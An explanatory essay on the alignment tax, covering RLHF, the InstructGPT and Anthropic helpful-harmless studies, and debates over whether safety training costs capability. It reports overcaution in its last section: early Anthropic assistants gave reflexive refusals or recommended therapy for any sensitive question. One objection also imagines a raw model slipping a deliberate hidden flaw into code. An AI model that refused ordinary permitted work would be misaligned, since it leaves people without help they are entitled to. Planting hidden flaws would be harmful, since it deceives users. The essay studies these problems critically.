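# How large is the alignment tax? What commercial post-training has shown

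## What an alignment tax is and what post-training does

An alignment tax is the performance lost, and the extra money, developers' time and computing power spent, in making an AI system aligned rather than unaligned. An aligned system, roughly speaking, tries to do what people want of it and avoids doing harm. The entry on the term at LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI risk, describes two extremes. In the best case, a developer loses nothing by aligning a system and so has no reason to release it unaligned. In the worst case, alignment removes everything the system could do, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and no system. Real systems presumably fall in between, and there has been evidence about where since 2022, when companies began to sell language models trained on people's judgements of their answers.

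### Where the idea came from

The worry was originally about time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) compares two projects to build an advanced AI, both with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of success. The other cuts every corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. In the copy on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky claims that the careful project will normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. For example, if the careless project takes two years, the careful one would normally take at least three.

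He argued from ordinary engineering that a careful team has to build extra parts for monitoring, test for longer, and give up quick solutions it cannot inspect. He pointed to NASA, which by his account wrote almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line, and to rockets, where most of the money goes into preventing an explosion. These examples do not measure the alignment tax, and his argument concerns a system far beyond any product then on sale. It also holds only to the extent that aligning an AI resembles launching a probe that nobody can repair afterwards.

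The earliest use of the exact phrase cited in Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* is in a talk that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave in San Francisco on 29 August 2019. He credited the idea to Yudkowsky and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", meaning the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is simply as competent as possible. He later posted the talk's overview slide in *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019). The slide divides the work of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's effects, and the tax appears only under alignment, as the researcher Rohin Shah noted in a comment. So in Christiano's usage, making a model better at its job is not alignment. Later writers drew this distinction less strictly, which explains a good part of the disagreement over the size of the tax.

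Christiano distinguished two responses to the alignment tax. Developers and governments can pay it, which means persuading individual companies to accept it or, as the EA Forum entry on the subject adds, helping rivals coordinate so that they all pay. Researchers can reduce it by favouring algorithms that are easy to align and by finding less burdensome ways to align those already in use.

### Three kinds of tax, and why their size matters

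The larger the alignment tax, the harder it would be to persuade developers to accept it. Jan Leike, one of the leaders of OpenAI's alignment team in its early work on language models, explained the commercial pressure in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Suppose several companies have models of about equal ability, and one of them aligns its model in a way that makes it worse at a particular task. Customers who care about that task can move to a competitor. Leike thought that even a 10% penalty might be prohibitive, because businesses that use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. A monopolist would still have a problem, because a weaker model is worth less to its buyers and each day of delay means lost sales.

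He separated the costs into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes.

A performance tax is lost ability. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious safety measures that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer such measures and spread more widely, although, as he conceded, the products differed in other ways too. He also proposed turning the lost ability into money by asking how much extra computing the aligned model needs to recover its old score. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. (Leike puts four answers on a tenth of all tasks at 40%. By his own definition it should be 30%, since the first of the four is not extra.)

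A development tax is the money and effort spent on staff, computing and pay for the people who judge answers. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training its language model GPT-3 with human feedback to follow instructions, Leike's "pretty rough" guess was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Computing alone gives a much smaller figure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the two main training runs for the largest version took about 65 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation, which is under 2% of the 3,640 for GPT-3. Any quoted development tax therefore needs a note of which costs it includes.

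A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a raw model into one fit to release. Leike reported that this took about nine months for GPT-3 but had fallen to three by the time he wrote, because the team could reuse its data and code. He did not expect the time to stay this short, because he thought more capable models would at some point need different techniques.

Which of these matters most depends on the kind of competition. Daniel Kokotajlo had already drawn a similar distinction between performance, cost and date in *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020). He noted that in a pure race to be first, a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. Leike argues that even a large tax can be tolerable for an AI that does alignment research inside a laboratory, because it doesn't compete for customers. If that research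 would cost 1% of the budget for the next system, a 1,000% tax would raise the cost to only 11%.

### From base model to assistant

Most of the evidence since 2022 concerns post-training, which is all the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. A model that has not yet been post-trained is called a base model, and it is awkward to use. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert (2025) gives two large models the same opening words, about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, names George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both models had the fact, but the base model continued the text as if it were a web page, because it had learned to continue web pages.

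The classic way to get from one to the other is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues describe a convenient version to follow.

Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains on them as it did on web text, by predicting the next word. InstructGPT used about 13,000 requests at this stage. The model learns the question-and-answer format, but it never sees a bad answer marked as bad.

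The next step is to collect human comparisons. The model produces several answers to each request, and a person ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, so a modest amount of labour produces a lot of data. Their rankers were about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another roughly 73% of the time.

The comparisons then train a reward model (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model), a separate network that reads a request and an answer and returns a single number. If it gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

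P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training minimises −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the answer the person chose, so a confident wrong prediction adds much more to the loss than a less confident one.

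Last comes the reinforcement learning. The model answers fresh requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone this goes wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation of human taste and the language model will drift towards whatever the approximation overrates. The usual remedy is a KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, who devised the measure behind it). What the training maximises is

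reward − β × log(probability of the answer now / its probability under the SFT model).

If an answer has become 100 times as likely as it was after SFT, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 4.6. With β at 0.1, for example, the penalty is 0.46 points of reward, and the answer has to score at least that much higher to offset it. The developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model, train a new reward model and repeat the process.

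Current models also go through a later stage of post-training called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores the output, for instance by checking whether code passes its tests. Luv Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes this from preference training, in which a learned model does the scoring. The later stage is meant to make models better at mathematics and programming. Few people would call it alignment, but it is part of post-training.

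Amanda Askell, Yuntao Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed that an aligned assistant is helpful, honest and harmless, and much of the industry adopted this as the standard for what human judges should reward. A helpful assistant makes a clear, efficient attempt at the task and asks when it needs more information. An honest one is accurate and calibrated, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A harmless one does not insult or discriminate, and it politely refuses to help with dangerous acts. These aims can conflict. If someone wants help building a bomb to use on others, an assistant cannot both help that person and be harmless to the victims. Ouyang and colleagues faced the same conflict and prioritized helpfulness in training, but asked the contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness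 in the final evaluation.

Because this definition includes helpfulness in alignment, making a product more useful counts as aligning it, which makes a negative tax (an alignment bonus) quite likely from the start. Under Christiano's narrower usage, much of the same gain would count as competence.

### How to measure the tax, and against what

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, state the usual formula:

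tax = score before alignment − score after alignment,

with both scores on the same fixed suite of tests. A negative result is a bonus. The formula looks harmless, but the answer depends heavily on what is in the suite. The figures in this table are invented.

| Test (invented figures) | Before | After | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Translation | 60 | 58 | 2 |
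| Writing code | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| Users who prefer its answers | 22% | 78% | (bonus) |

The average tax is 3 points on the first two tests, but including the coding test turns it into an average bonus of 1.3 points. More than three in four users prefer the trained model, which is clearly a bonus too and shows that a model can score worse on a benchmark and still be a better product. Their preference can't be converted into points of reading comprehension.

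Real measurements vary in the same way. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested grammar in 101 languages using pairs of sentences, one correct and one not. When they checked which sentence Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, rated more probable, its score was 4.7 points lower after post-training. When they prompted the model to say which sentence was correct, its score was 0.85 points higher after post-training, a gain small enough to be noise. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports an even wider spread across tasks after one kind of preference training. Scores fell by 0.55 on extracting information (a drop too small to detect), 3.5 on producing structured data, and 30 on a routing task.

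The effect of alignment also depends on model size. Askell and colleagues placed 14 sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant before each problem, without training the models further. With this prompt, the small models did worse on Python tests and the two largest did better. The researchers cautioned that heavier interventions than prompting might still reduce performance.

Researchers use at least three different baselines for performance "before" alignment. One is the base model, as in Chen and Jumelet. Comparing against it captures everything that post-training does, including training for skills unrelated to safety. This is the easiest comparison when a developer publishes both versions, but the least realistic commercially, since few customers would choose the base model.

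Comparing a model with a helpful-only version, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, isolates what the model loses from harmlessness training. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compared helpful-only models with models trained to be both helpful and harmless, and found the helpful-only ones far easier to provoke into harmful answers. Outsiders have difficulty making this comparison because companies have little reason to release helpful-only models.

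For a company's decision, the most relevant baseline is the product it would otherwise have shipped. Nobody can observe that product, so researchers approximate it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares finished models with and without one added alignment stage, and finds that average benchmark scores are 2–4 points lower with it. Leike uses the same baseline informally when he asks what DALL·E 2 could have done without its restrictions. Researchers can easily mix up baselines. Sun and colleagues, for example, define the tax relative to the pre-trained model, but run their experiments on versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 that had already had instruction training.

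Because the definition is so loose, people can look at the same commercial record and disagree about how large the tax was. Some hold that alignment training did more good than harm, because customers preferred the trained models and the losses on benchmarks were small. Others reply that the gain came from helpfulness and hid a separate tax from safety, which takes the form of refusals, filters and delays. Still others think that none of these results measures the tax that matters, which will arise when models do work that people can no longer check.

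## The view that alignment training paid for itself

The case for a small or negative tax rests mainly on two papers from 2022, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Each company trained language models on people's judgements, found that people much preferred the trained models, and then checked whether the training had made the models less capable. OpenAI's researchers called RLHF "a low-tax alignment technique". Anthropic's researchers went further, and when they asked whether alignment training compromises a model's abilities, they answered "an almost-categorical no" for large models. People who hold this view still start from these two papers, although the models in them are long obsolete.

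### How OpenAI trained and tested InstructGPT

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. It could do a wide range of tasks, but it often failed to do the one the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues tried to fix this by training it on human feedback instead of making it bigger.

They found their 40 or so contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. A screening test checked how well candidates recognised sensitive text and how often they agreed with the researchers' own rankings. The requests came partly from the contractors and partly from OpenAI's customers:

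| Training stage | Requests from contractors | Requests from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Contractors had to write most of the first set of prompts because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions. Once OpenAI offered an early InstructGPT in its Playground, a web page for trying out models, customers there supplied most of the rest, so the data resembled what people wanted from the product. About 57% of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Only about 18% were for classification or answers to questions, the tasks academic tests mostly used because a program can grade them.

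The researchers trained InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Contractors compared answers to requests from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

Part of that gap arose because GPT-3 works much better with careful prompting. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave it a few-shot prompt, which puts worked examples of following instructions before the request. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the team used the one that scored best. GPT-3's share of wins rose from 15% to 29%, but InstructGPT still won 71% of the time.

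Leike's method of converting performance into computing gives a heavily negative tax here. The computing needed to run a model grows roughly in line with its number of parameters, so a company satisfied with GPT-3's ratings from these contractors could have matched them with the small InstructGPT for around 1% of the running cost.

The model might have learned only the tastes of 40 people, so the researchers hired a second group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did. The researchers also divided the original contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by contractors in the group left out.

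The requests might also have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for it. Requests written for GPT-3 gave much the same result, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse on them. These checks still leave out many people, because both groups of contractors came from the same suppliers and nearly all the requests were in English. The judges also had to guess what each customer had wanted.

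InstructGPT also made up facts less often than GPT-3, 21% of the time against 41%, on tasks such as summarization where the answer should use only the supplied text. It was better at following explicit limits such as "two paragraphs or less". It could answer questions about code and follow instructions in French, though the training data contained very little of either. But it often replied to French instructions in English.

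The researchers also trained two other copies of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, public collections of academic language tasks rephrased as instructions. InstructGPT's answers beat theirs 78% and 79% of the time. Training on around a million benchmark-style examples had produced a worse assistant than training on a few tens of thousands of requests like those customers sent. A few points lost on an academic benchmark may therefore be a poor measure of what customers have lost.

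### Winning back the benchmark scores

After ordinary RLHF, the 175-billion-parameter model scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests. These included SQuADv2 (reading comprehension, with some questions that can't be answered from the passage), DROP (questions that require counting or arithmetic on a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a short scene) and French-to-English translation. The researchers called this an alignment tax and set out to remove it.

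Their remedy was to keep showing the model ordinary text during the reinforcement learning. They named the result PPO-ptx, after proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm they used, with pretraining text added. The training maximises

average over requests of [ r(x, y) − β × log( p(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ × average over pretraining text of [ log p(z) ].

x is a customer's request, y is the model's answer, and p is the probability that the model being trained assigns. The part in square brackets is the reward minus the KL penalty, as in ordinary RLHF. OpenAI set β at 0.02, so an answer that had become 100 times as likely lost only about 0.09 points.

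In the last term, z is a passage drawn at random from GPT-3's original training data, and log p(z) rises when the model predicts that passage better, which is what GPT-3 was originally trained to do. With γ at 27.8, a fall of 0.1 in the average log probability of such passages lowers the objective as much as losing 2.78 points of reward. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary PPO.

At each step, the program calculates one adjustment that would improve the answers to customers and another that would improve prediction of the pretraining text, then changes the model by the sum of the two. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every practice answer, or about two million over the 256,000 answers in a run. If a change would raise the reward model's score but damage the model's French, the adjustment from the French passages in the pretraining text works against it.

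The researchers also tried the simpler option of a larger β, but the reward fell significantly and the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered. A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to answers to customers' requests, so it does little to protect skills that those requests seldom use. Mixing in pretraining text worked better. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a γ of 20 or more reversed the declines on both benchmarks and lowered the reward only slightly.

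PPO-ptx reduced the performance losses on every affected test and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, while the contractors' preferences hardly changed. The finished model still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation, so a performance tax remained, but on tasks that made up little of what customers asked for. The researchers also warned that the pretraining text might bring back undesirable behaviour, since GPT-3 had learned such behaviour from it.

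The remedy took additional computing to process the extra text, so in Leike's terms, OpenAI reduced the performance tax partly by adding to the development tax. The two training stages together still used under 2% of GPT-3's computing. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, or 0.13% of GPT-3's 3,640, and reinforcement learning with PPO-ptx took 60, or 1.65%. These figures leave out the reward model, abandoned experiments and the contractors' pay, which helps explain why Leike's guess for the whole effort was several times higher. Ouyang and colleagues thought the full cost, including data and experiments, was still modest compared with GPT-3's. Human feedback had helped users more than a hundredfold increase in model size, so they concluded that aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. They limited this conclusion to "our customers' natural language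 task distribution".

### How much safer InstructGPT was

InstructGPT was much more useful than GPT-3, but its safety improved less consistently. To measure toxicity, the researchers gave the models the beginnings of sentences, many of them unpleasant, and had software and contractors rate the continuations. When the prompt also asked for a polite and respectful continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

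Better instruction-following explains all three results. InstructGPT was better at being either polite or offensive on request. The researchers regarded this obedience as perhaps its greatest limitation. Because they had put helpfulness first in training, they had not taught the model to refuse harmful requests. They planned to explore refusals later and already saw a risk that a model would over-generalise and refuse harmless requests.

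Bias did not improve either. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ only in a detail such as "he" or "she", and measured how evenly each model divided its probability between them. Their measure was entropy, which is one bit for an even split and falls as the split becomes lopsided. InstructGPT scored much like GPT-3, and it scored worse when asked to be respectful. The result may overstate the problem, because the measure counts any strong preference as bias, whether or not it matches a stereotype, and the instructed models seemed to have stronger preferences in general.

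The record on truthfulness is better, though the paper describes the gain in two ways. According to the introduction, InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The results section, which relies on human ratings, describes the gains as small but significant. The human ratings are the safer guide, because the researchers thank two of the test's creators in the acknowledgements for pointing out that automatic scoring had overstated the improvement. Even by the human ratings, the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model, which beat the full GPT-3 on preference, did slightly worse on truthfulness than a GPT-3 of its own size.

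Trying to make the model honest may have caused some of its mistakes. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT listed the factors involved and said nobody could accurately predict the result, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. The researchers suspected that contractors had rewarded hedging because their instructions favoured admitting uncertainty. This hedging was a small performance tax on an easy question, and no benchmark in the paper measured it.

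### Anthropic's alignment bonus

InstructGPT had no specific training to be harmless, so its results could not show whether such training causes little loss of capability. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* provides stronger evidence. In one set of conversations, workers asked a model for help and chose the better of two replies. In another, they tried to provoke it into bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply. Anthropic trained models on both sets, although the two kinds of data favour conflicting behaviour.

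The researchers then compared models of many sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, with the raw models from which each had been trained. They averaged accuracy over seven tests, which covered school and professional exam questions, science, trivia, common sense and story completion. They tested each model zero-shot, with no worked examples, and few-shot, with several.

Small models got worse, and the paper describes their alignment taxes as "severe". The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better than their raw versions zero-shot and about the same few-shot. The researchers called these gains "alignment bonuses" and put the line between taxes and bonuses at roughly 10 billion parameters. TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, was the one exception to the larger models' improvement.

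Their explanation was that larger models learn new things with less damage to what they already know. Aligned behaviour, they wrote, is "just another capability", and a large model has room for it alongside its other capabilities. They added that anyone who had studied only small models would have concluded that alignment training substantially weakens a model's other capabilities.

They acknowledged another possible explanation. Their human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better than small ones. This can't easily explain the whole pattern, because the 13-billion-parameter model also improved with data from a model four times its size. But it could have made the small models look worse than they would have with feedback on their own answers. The format of the multiple-choice questions also exaggerated the contrast, because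 listing the options tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

OpenAI's results suggest that model size alone doesn't determine the alignment tax. Its 175-billion-parameter model was far larger than any of Anthropic's, yet it lost points on public benchmarks until the researchers mixed in text from its original training, which Anthropic did not do. The two teams mostly used different tests, and OpenAI's included translation and reading comprehension, which require the model to write out its answers. On HellaSwag, which both used, Anthropic's large models improved while OpenAI's got worse under PPO without the added text. The teams also prepared their models differently before the reinforcement learning. Neither paper isolates which difference mattered. The claim that large models have no alignment tax was true for Anthropic's training method and tests, but not for every large model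 in 2022.

Anthropic tested whether alignment training harms specialised skills. Its researchers gave the usual conversational training, which contained almost no code, to models that had already had extra training on Python. Small models became worse at writing short programs, but larger ones became better. In a separate experiment, reward models trained on a mixture of conversations and article summaries judged each type as well as reward models trained on that type alone. From results like these, the researchers concluded that "there's little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment".

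The bonus may be smaller than it first appears. The researchers called the coding gains modest, and a raw code model with a well-chosen prompt did slightly better than the aligned one. When they put faulty code in the prompt, the aligned models had no advantage. The bonus also disappeared in few-shot tests, where each model had worked examples in its prompt. A good prompt also narrowed GPT-3's deficit against InstructGPT.

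These results suggest that much of the bonus came from making existing ability easier to reach, as in Lambert's comparison of Llama and Tülu. That benefits customers greatly, since most don't want to spend an hour composing a prompt. The results are weaker evidence that alignment gives a model new abilities. The Anthropic researchers reasoned that a truly helpful model should do as well from a plain request as a raw model does from worked examples, and said that even after training, their models were "very far" from this.

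Their safety claims were also cautious. The trained models were harder to provoke, and the large ones were more truthful. They described people of all races and religions more favourably, but their gender biases closely followed those of the raw models. The researchers had studied average behaviour rather than worst cases, and worried that the models might be aligned only "on the surface".

### Windfalls and the negative tax

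Later writers turned these findings into a general argument about incentives. Brady, head of engineering at the AI research assistant company Elicit, calls the opposite of an alignment tax an alignment windfall. By his definitions, an investment that should help align very powerful future AI is a tax if the company expects to lose money on it over the next three to twelve months, and a windfall if it expects to make money. His leading example of a windfall is RLHF, which had a substantial cost but resulted in a product worth far more.

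He argues that a start-up tries many things quickly and keeps whatever makes money, so it will avoid taxes and take windfalls whether or not it cares about safety. But it can only take the windfalls it knows about. Start-ups rarely plan far ahead, and a company that finds a profitable method tends to keep it secret. Researchers can therefore make AI safer by finding windfalls and publicising them. Governments can create more windfalls with rules that make unsafe products more expensive, and customers can create them by paying for safety, as Volvo's customers did.

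Brady offers Elicit's own method as another example. The company breaks a research question into small steps, each simple enough for a person to check, instead of asking one large model for a finished answer. People who rely on a literature review need it to be accurate, so a system they can inspect is safer and easier to sell. Brady has an obvious interest in the example, and it applies less to customers who want a quick draft or light entertainment, because they gain less from being able to check each step.

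AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research programme, made a more political version of this argument in early 2025 in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*. The essay addressed American policymakers when Vice President JD Vance was urging governments to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety. It accepts that countries and companies will compete, and argues that alignment helps them to win. It says the leading laboratories use RLHF because competition requires it, not necessarily because they care about alignment, and concludes that "on balance, alignment is not a cost".

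The essay compares aligned AI with the F-16 fighter. Military leaders at first thought its designers naive for insisting on a light, agile aircraft, but it performed so well that air forces around the world bought it. Where alignment does have drawbacks at first, the essay predicts that research will reduce them, as happened with precision-guided weapons. It therefore proposes that the government give grants, computing credits and preference in contracts to firms that adopt good alignment methods, without penalizing those that don't. The comparison shows that a constraint can turn out to be an advantage, but evidence about AI is needed to tell whether alignment is one.

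AE Studio lists ten papers from 2023 to 2025 as that evidence, and they vary in how well they support the case. Some are directly about alignment. Aligner, for instance, is a small add-on model that corrects a larger model's answers, making them more helpful, harmless and honest at once. Another paper reports fewer invented facts from models trained with human feedback to look up documents before answering.

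At least four of the ten, however, mainly help models get more right answers. One has a model check each step of its reasoning, another trains it to criticise wrong solutions, a third gives it feedback on each step of a mathematical argument, and a fourth has it combine and refine several candidate plans. These gains are real, but they count as competence on Christiano's narrower usage. Another paper on the list averages a model's weights from before and after RLHF so that it keeps more of its old abilities. This suggests that the tax can be small, but it presupposes that RLHF imposed one.

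The argument had changed since 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic measured what one kind of training did to particular models. AE Studio instead predicted that reliable AI will win customers and that alignment research is the way to build it. AE Studio concedes that not every technique will have a negative tax and that RLHF has serious shortcomings as an alignment technique. Much of its evidence also concerns reasoning, which companies now improve largely by rewarding answers that a program can check. When a current model beats its base model at mathematics, less of the improvement can be credited to human feedback than in 2022.

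### Objections to calling the tax negative

Readers on alignment forums have challenged the idea of a negative tax. Some question whether RLHF solves the important problem at all, or point out that "alignment tax" can refer to different quantities. Others accept the evidence but dispute what it shows about the tax.

One objection is that a method can make an AI both safer and more capable even though the safety part, taken alone, carries a tax. For example, an AI agent might stop before each action to predict the result. Predicting whether a plan will work makes the agent more capable. Predicting whether it will also hurt somebody takes slightly longer, so the ethical part carries a small tax even though the method as a whole is well worth using. Similarly, if RLHF's judges had rewarded only helpfulness, the model would probably have been at least as capable. Defenders of the negative tax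 accept this for many methods. They hope to find others in which the safe behaviour itself makes the AI more capable. An AI might cooperate better, for example, because it takes other people's interests into account, but they admit that this is speculative.

Another reader thought comparing a raw model with a trained one was close to circular, because a model that doesn't follow your instructions is neither useful nor aligned. Under a real tax, this reader said, the raw model would be hard to get work from, but with the right prompt and some luck it would show great skill, or write professional code with a deliberate flaw hidden in it. The trained model would reliably write honest, clumsy code. This is a fair test, and the 2022 results mostly favour the optimists. Even with a good prompt, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT, and the raw Python model beat Anthropic's aligned one only slightly.

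A third reply is based on opportunity cost. Suppose a company spends $1 million on alignment training and its product improves by five points, when spending the same money on a larger model would have improved it by eight. The product is then three points worse than it could have been. By this standard, alignment training has to improve the product more than the best alternative use of the money would. InstructGPT met that standard in 2022, when training that used under 2% of GPT-3's computing raised people's preference for the model's answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did. So large a gain was possible because hardly anyone had yet trained a model of that size to follow instructions. A company that already does so has to compare what another $1 million of alignment training would add with what the money would achieve elsewhere.

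The most abstract objection comes from the theory of rational agents. If an agent is pursuing one goal as well as possible, requiring it to respect a second goal cannot improve its performance on the first and may worsen it. This is mathematically correct, because the requirement only removes options, and the best choice from a smaller set cannot beat the best choice from a larger set that contains it. Defenders reply that developers should build concern for others into the agent's own goal, so that no second goal constrains it. But an agent with this changed goal might still do worse at the original task.

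The theorem matters less for the models of 2022, which were far from making the best possible use of their abilities. Much of what GPT-3 had learned went unused, and human feedback recovered some of it. A negative tax of this kind can last only as long as the unaligned alternative also has unused abilities, and a developer could draw those out by other means, including feedback that rewards helpfulness and ignores harm.

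## The view that gains in helpfulness hid the cost of safety

Sceptics of the negative tax point out that InstructGPT had no separate harmlessness training. They argue that post-training combines instruction-following, which helps sell the model, with harm avoidance, which carries a tax. A company that measures only the combined effect can report a gain that hides this tax.

A little algebra shows how this could happen. Let S be a model's score on some test, and compare a raw model, a helpful-only model and a model trained to be both helpful and harmless:

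S(both) − S(raw) = [S(helpful) − S(raw)] − [S(helpful) − S(both)].

The first bracket is the gain from helpfulness training, and the second is the tax from harmlessness training. If the raw model scored 40, the helpful-only model 70 and the combined model 66 (invented numbers), the two kinds of training together would add 26 points, even though harmlessness training lowered the score by 4. Anthropic's alignment bonus is a measurement of the left-hand side, because it compares raw models with models trained on both kinds of data. Measuring the tax also requires a helpful-only model. Someone who holds this view can still think harmlessness training is worth the 4-point loss.

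### Two sets of data in conflict

Anthropic's researchers tested the conflict directly in an early paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained preference models on mixtures that ranged from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. Every mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, so no model had the advantage of more data. They tested each model on both kinds of comparison.

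A preference model picking at random would be right half the time. Models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did far worse than that on the other kind, so they must have learned something systematically wrong for it. A model trained on helpfulness alone learns to favour full, cooperative answers, but the fuller answer is usually the worse one when somebody wants help planning a bank robbery. Training on harmlessness alone teaches a model to favour evasion, which is the wrong choice when somebody wants help with an essay.

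This conflict did not appear everywhere. Adding article summaries to the mixture, for instance, did not worsen the preference models' performance. This fits the sceptics' view because it suggests that the conflict comes from harm avoidance rather than from training for several purposes at once.

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's data, some for helpfulness, some for harmlessness and some for both. They then tested the models on pairs of answers. The table gives the average share of pairs in which the models chose the correct answer.

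| Correct choice | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a safe question that resembles an unsafe one | 91% | 6% | 64% |
| Refuse an unsafe question from the same test | 12% | 99% | 86% |
| Refuse an offensive request | 19% | 99% | 87% |
| Refuse a dangerous request | 0.2% | 96% | 42% |

The combined models were a reasonable compromise on the first three rows, but on dangerous requests they preferred the wrong answer more than half the time.

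The researchers then looked for a cause inside the networks. They identified the units that were most active for each aim. Of the units important to either aim, about half were important to both, compared with about 30% expected by chance. They then copied the activity of these shared units into the combined model, first from the helpful-only model and then from the harmless-only one. On safety tasks, the two changes tended to push the combined model's accuracy in opposite directions. On helpfulness tasks the result was close to zero, so the evidence that the two aims compete for the same units comes mainly from the safety tasks.

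Harmlessness training also had an apparent benefit. In one test where the worse answer is superficially attractive, the harmless-only models chose correctly 74% of the time and the helpful-only models 23%. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a model harder to deceive. But in an easy test of ordinary helpfulness, the harmless-only models picked the better answer only 18% of the time. They may simply have rejected eager answers, which was the correct choice when the eager answer was the worse one.

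### Why the models learned to refuse

The conflict soon appeared in the assistants. Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's models gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question. If a user expressed any displeasure, the assistant might recommend therapy or other professional help. The researchers wrote that this greatly limited the models' usefulness. Tests of trivia and story completion would be unlikely to detect this performance tax.

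The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. A model can get a very good harmlessness score just by recognising harmful requests and replying "I can't answer that" to anything suspicious. To get a good helpfulness score, it has to do the task, such as writing a letter or explaining a tax form. When the researchers separated the two scores, they found that the assistant's harmlessness was already near the top of the range in the human comparisons, while its helpfulness was in the ordinary range and could still improve.

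Another experiment in the same paper shows that even a small model can be used to recognise harmful requests with few examples. A detector measured how far a request's internal representation in the network lay from those of ordinary requests, and was then given ten examples of harmful requests. It ranked a random harmful request as more suspicious than a random ordinary one about 86% of the time using a model with 13 million parameters, and about 94% of the time using one with 52 billion.

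The way Anthropic collected its data further encouraged the model to refuse. Each attempt to provoke the model continued from the reply that the worker had marked as more harmful. This helped the researchers explore how badly the model could behave, but after the first exchange the data contained no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. The model learned which kinds of replies to avoid, and refusing was the simplest way to avoid them.

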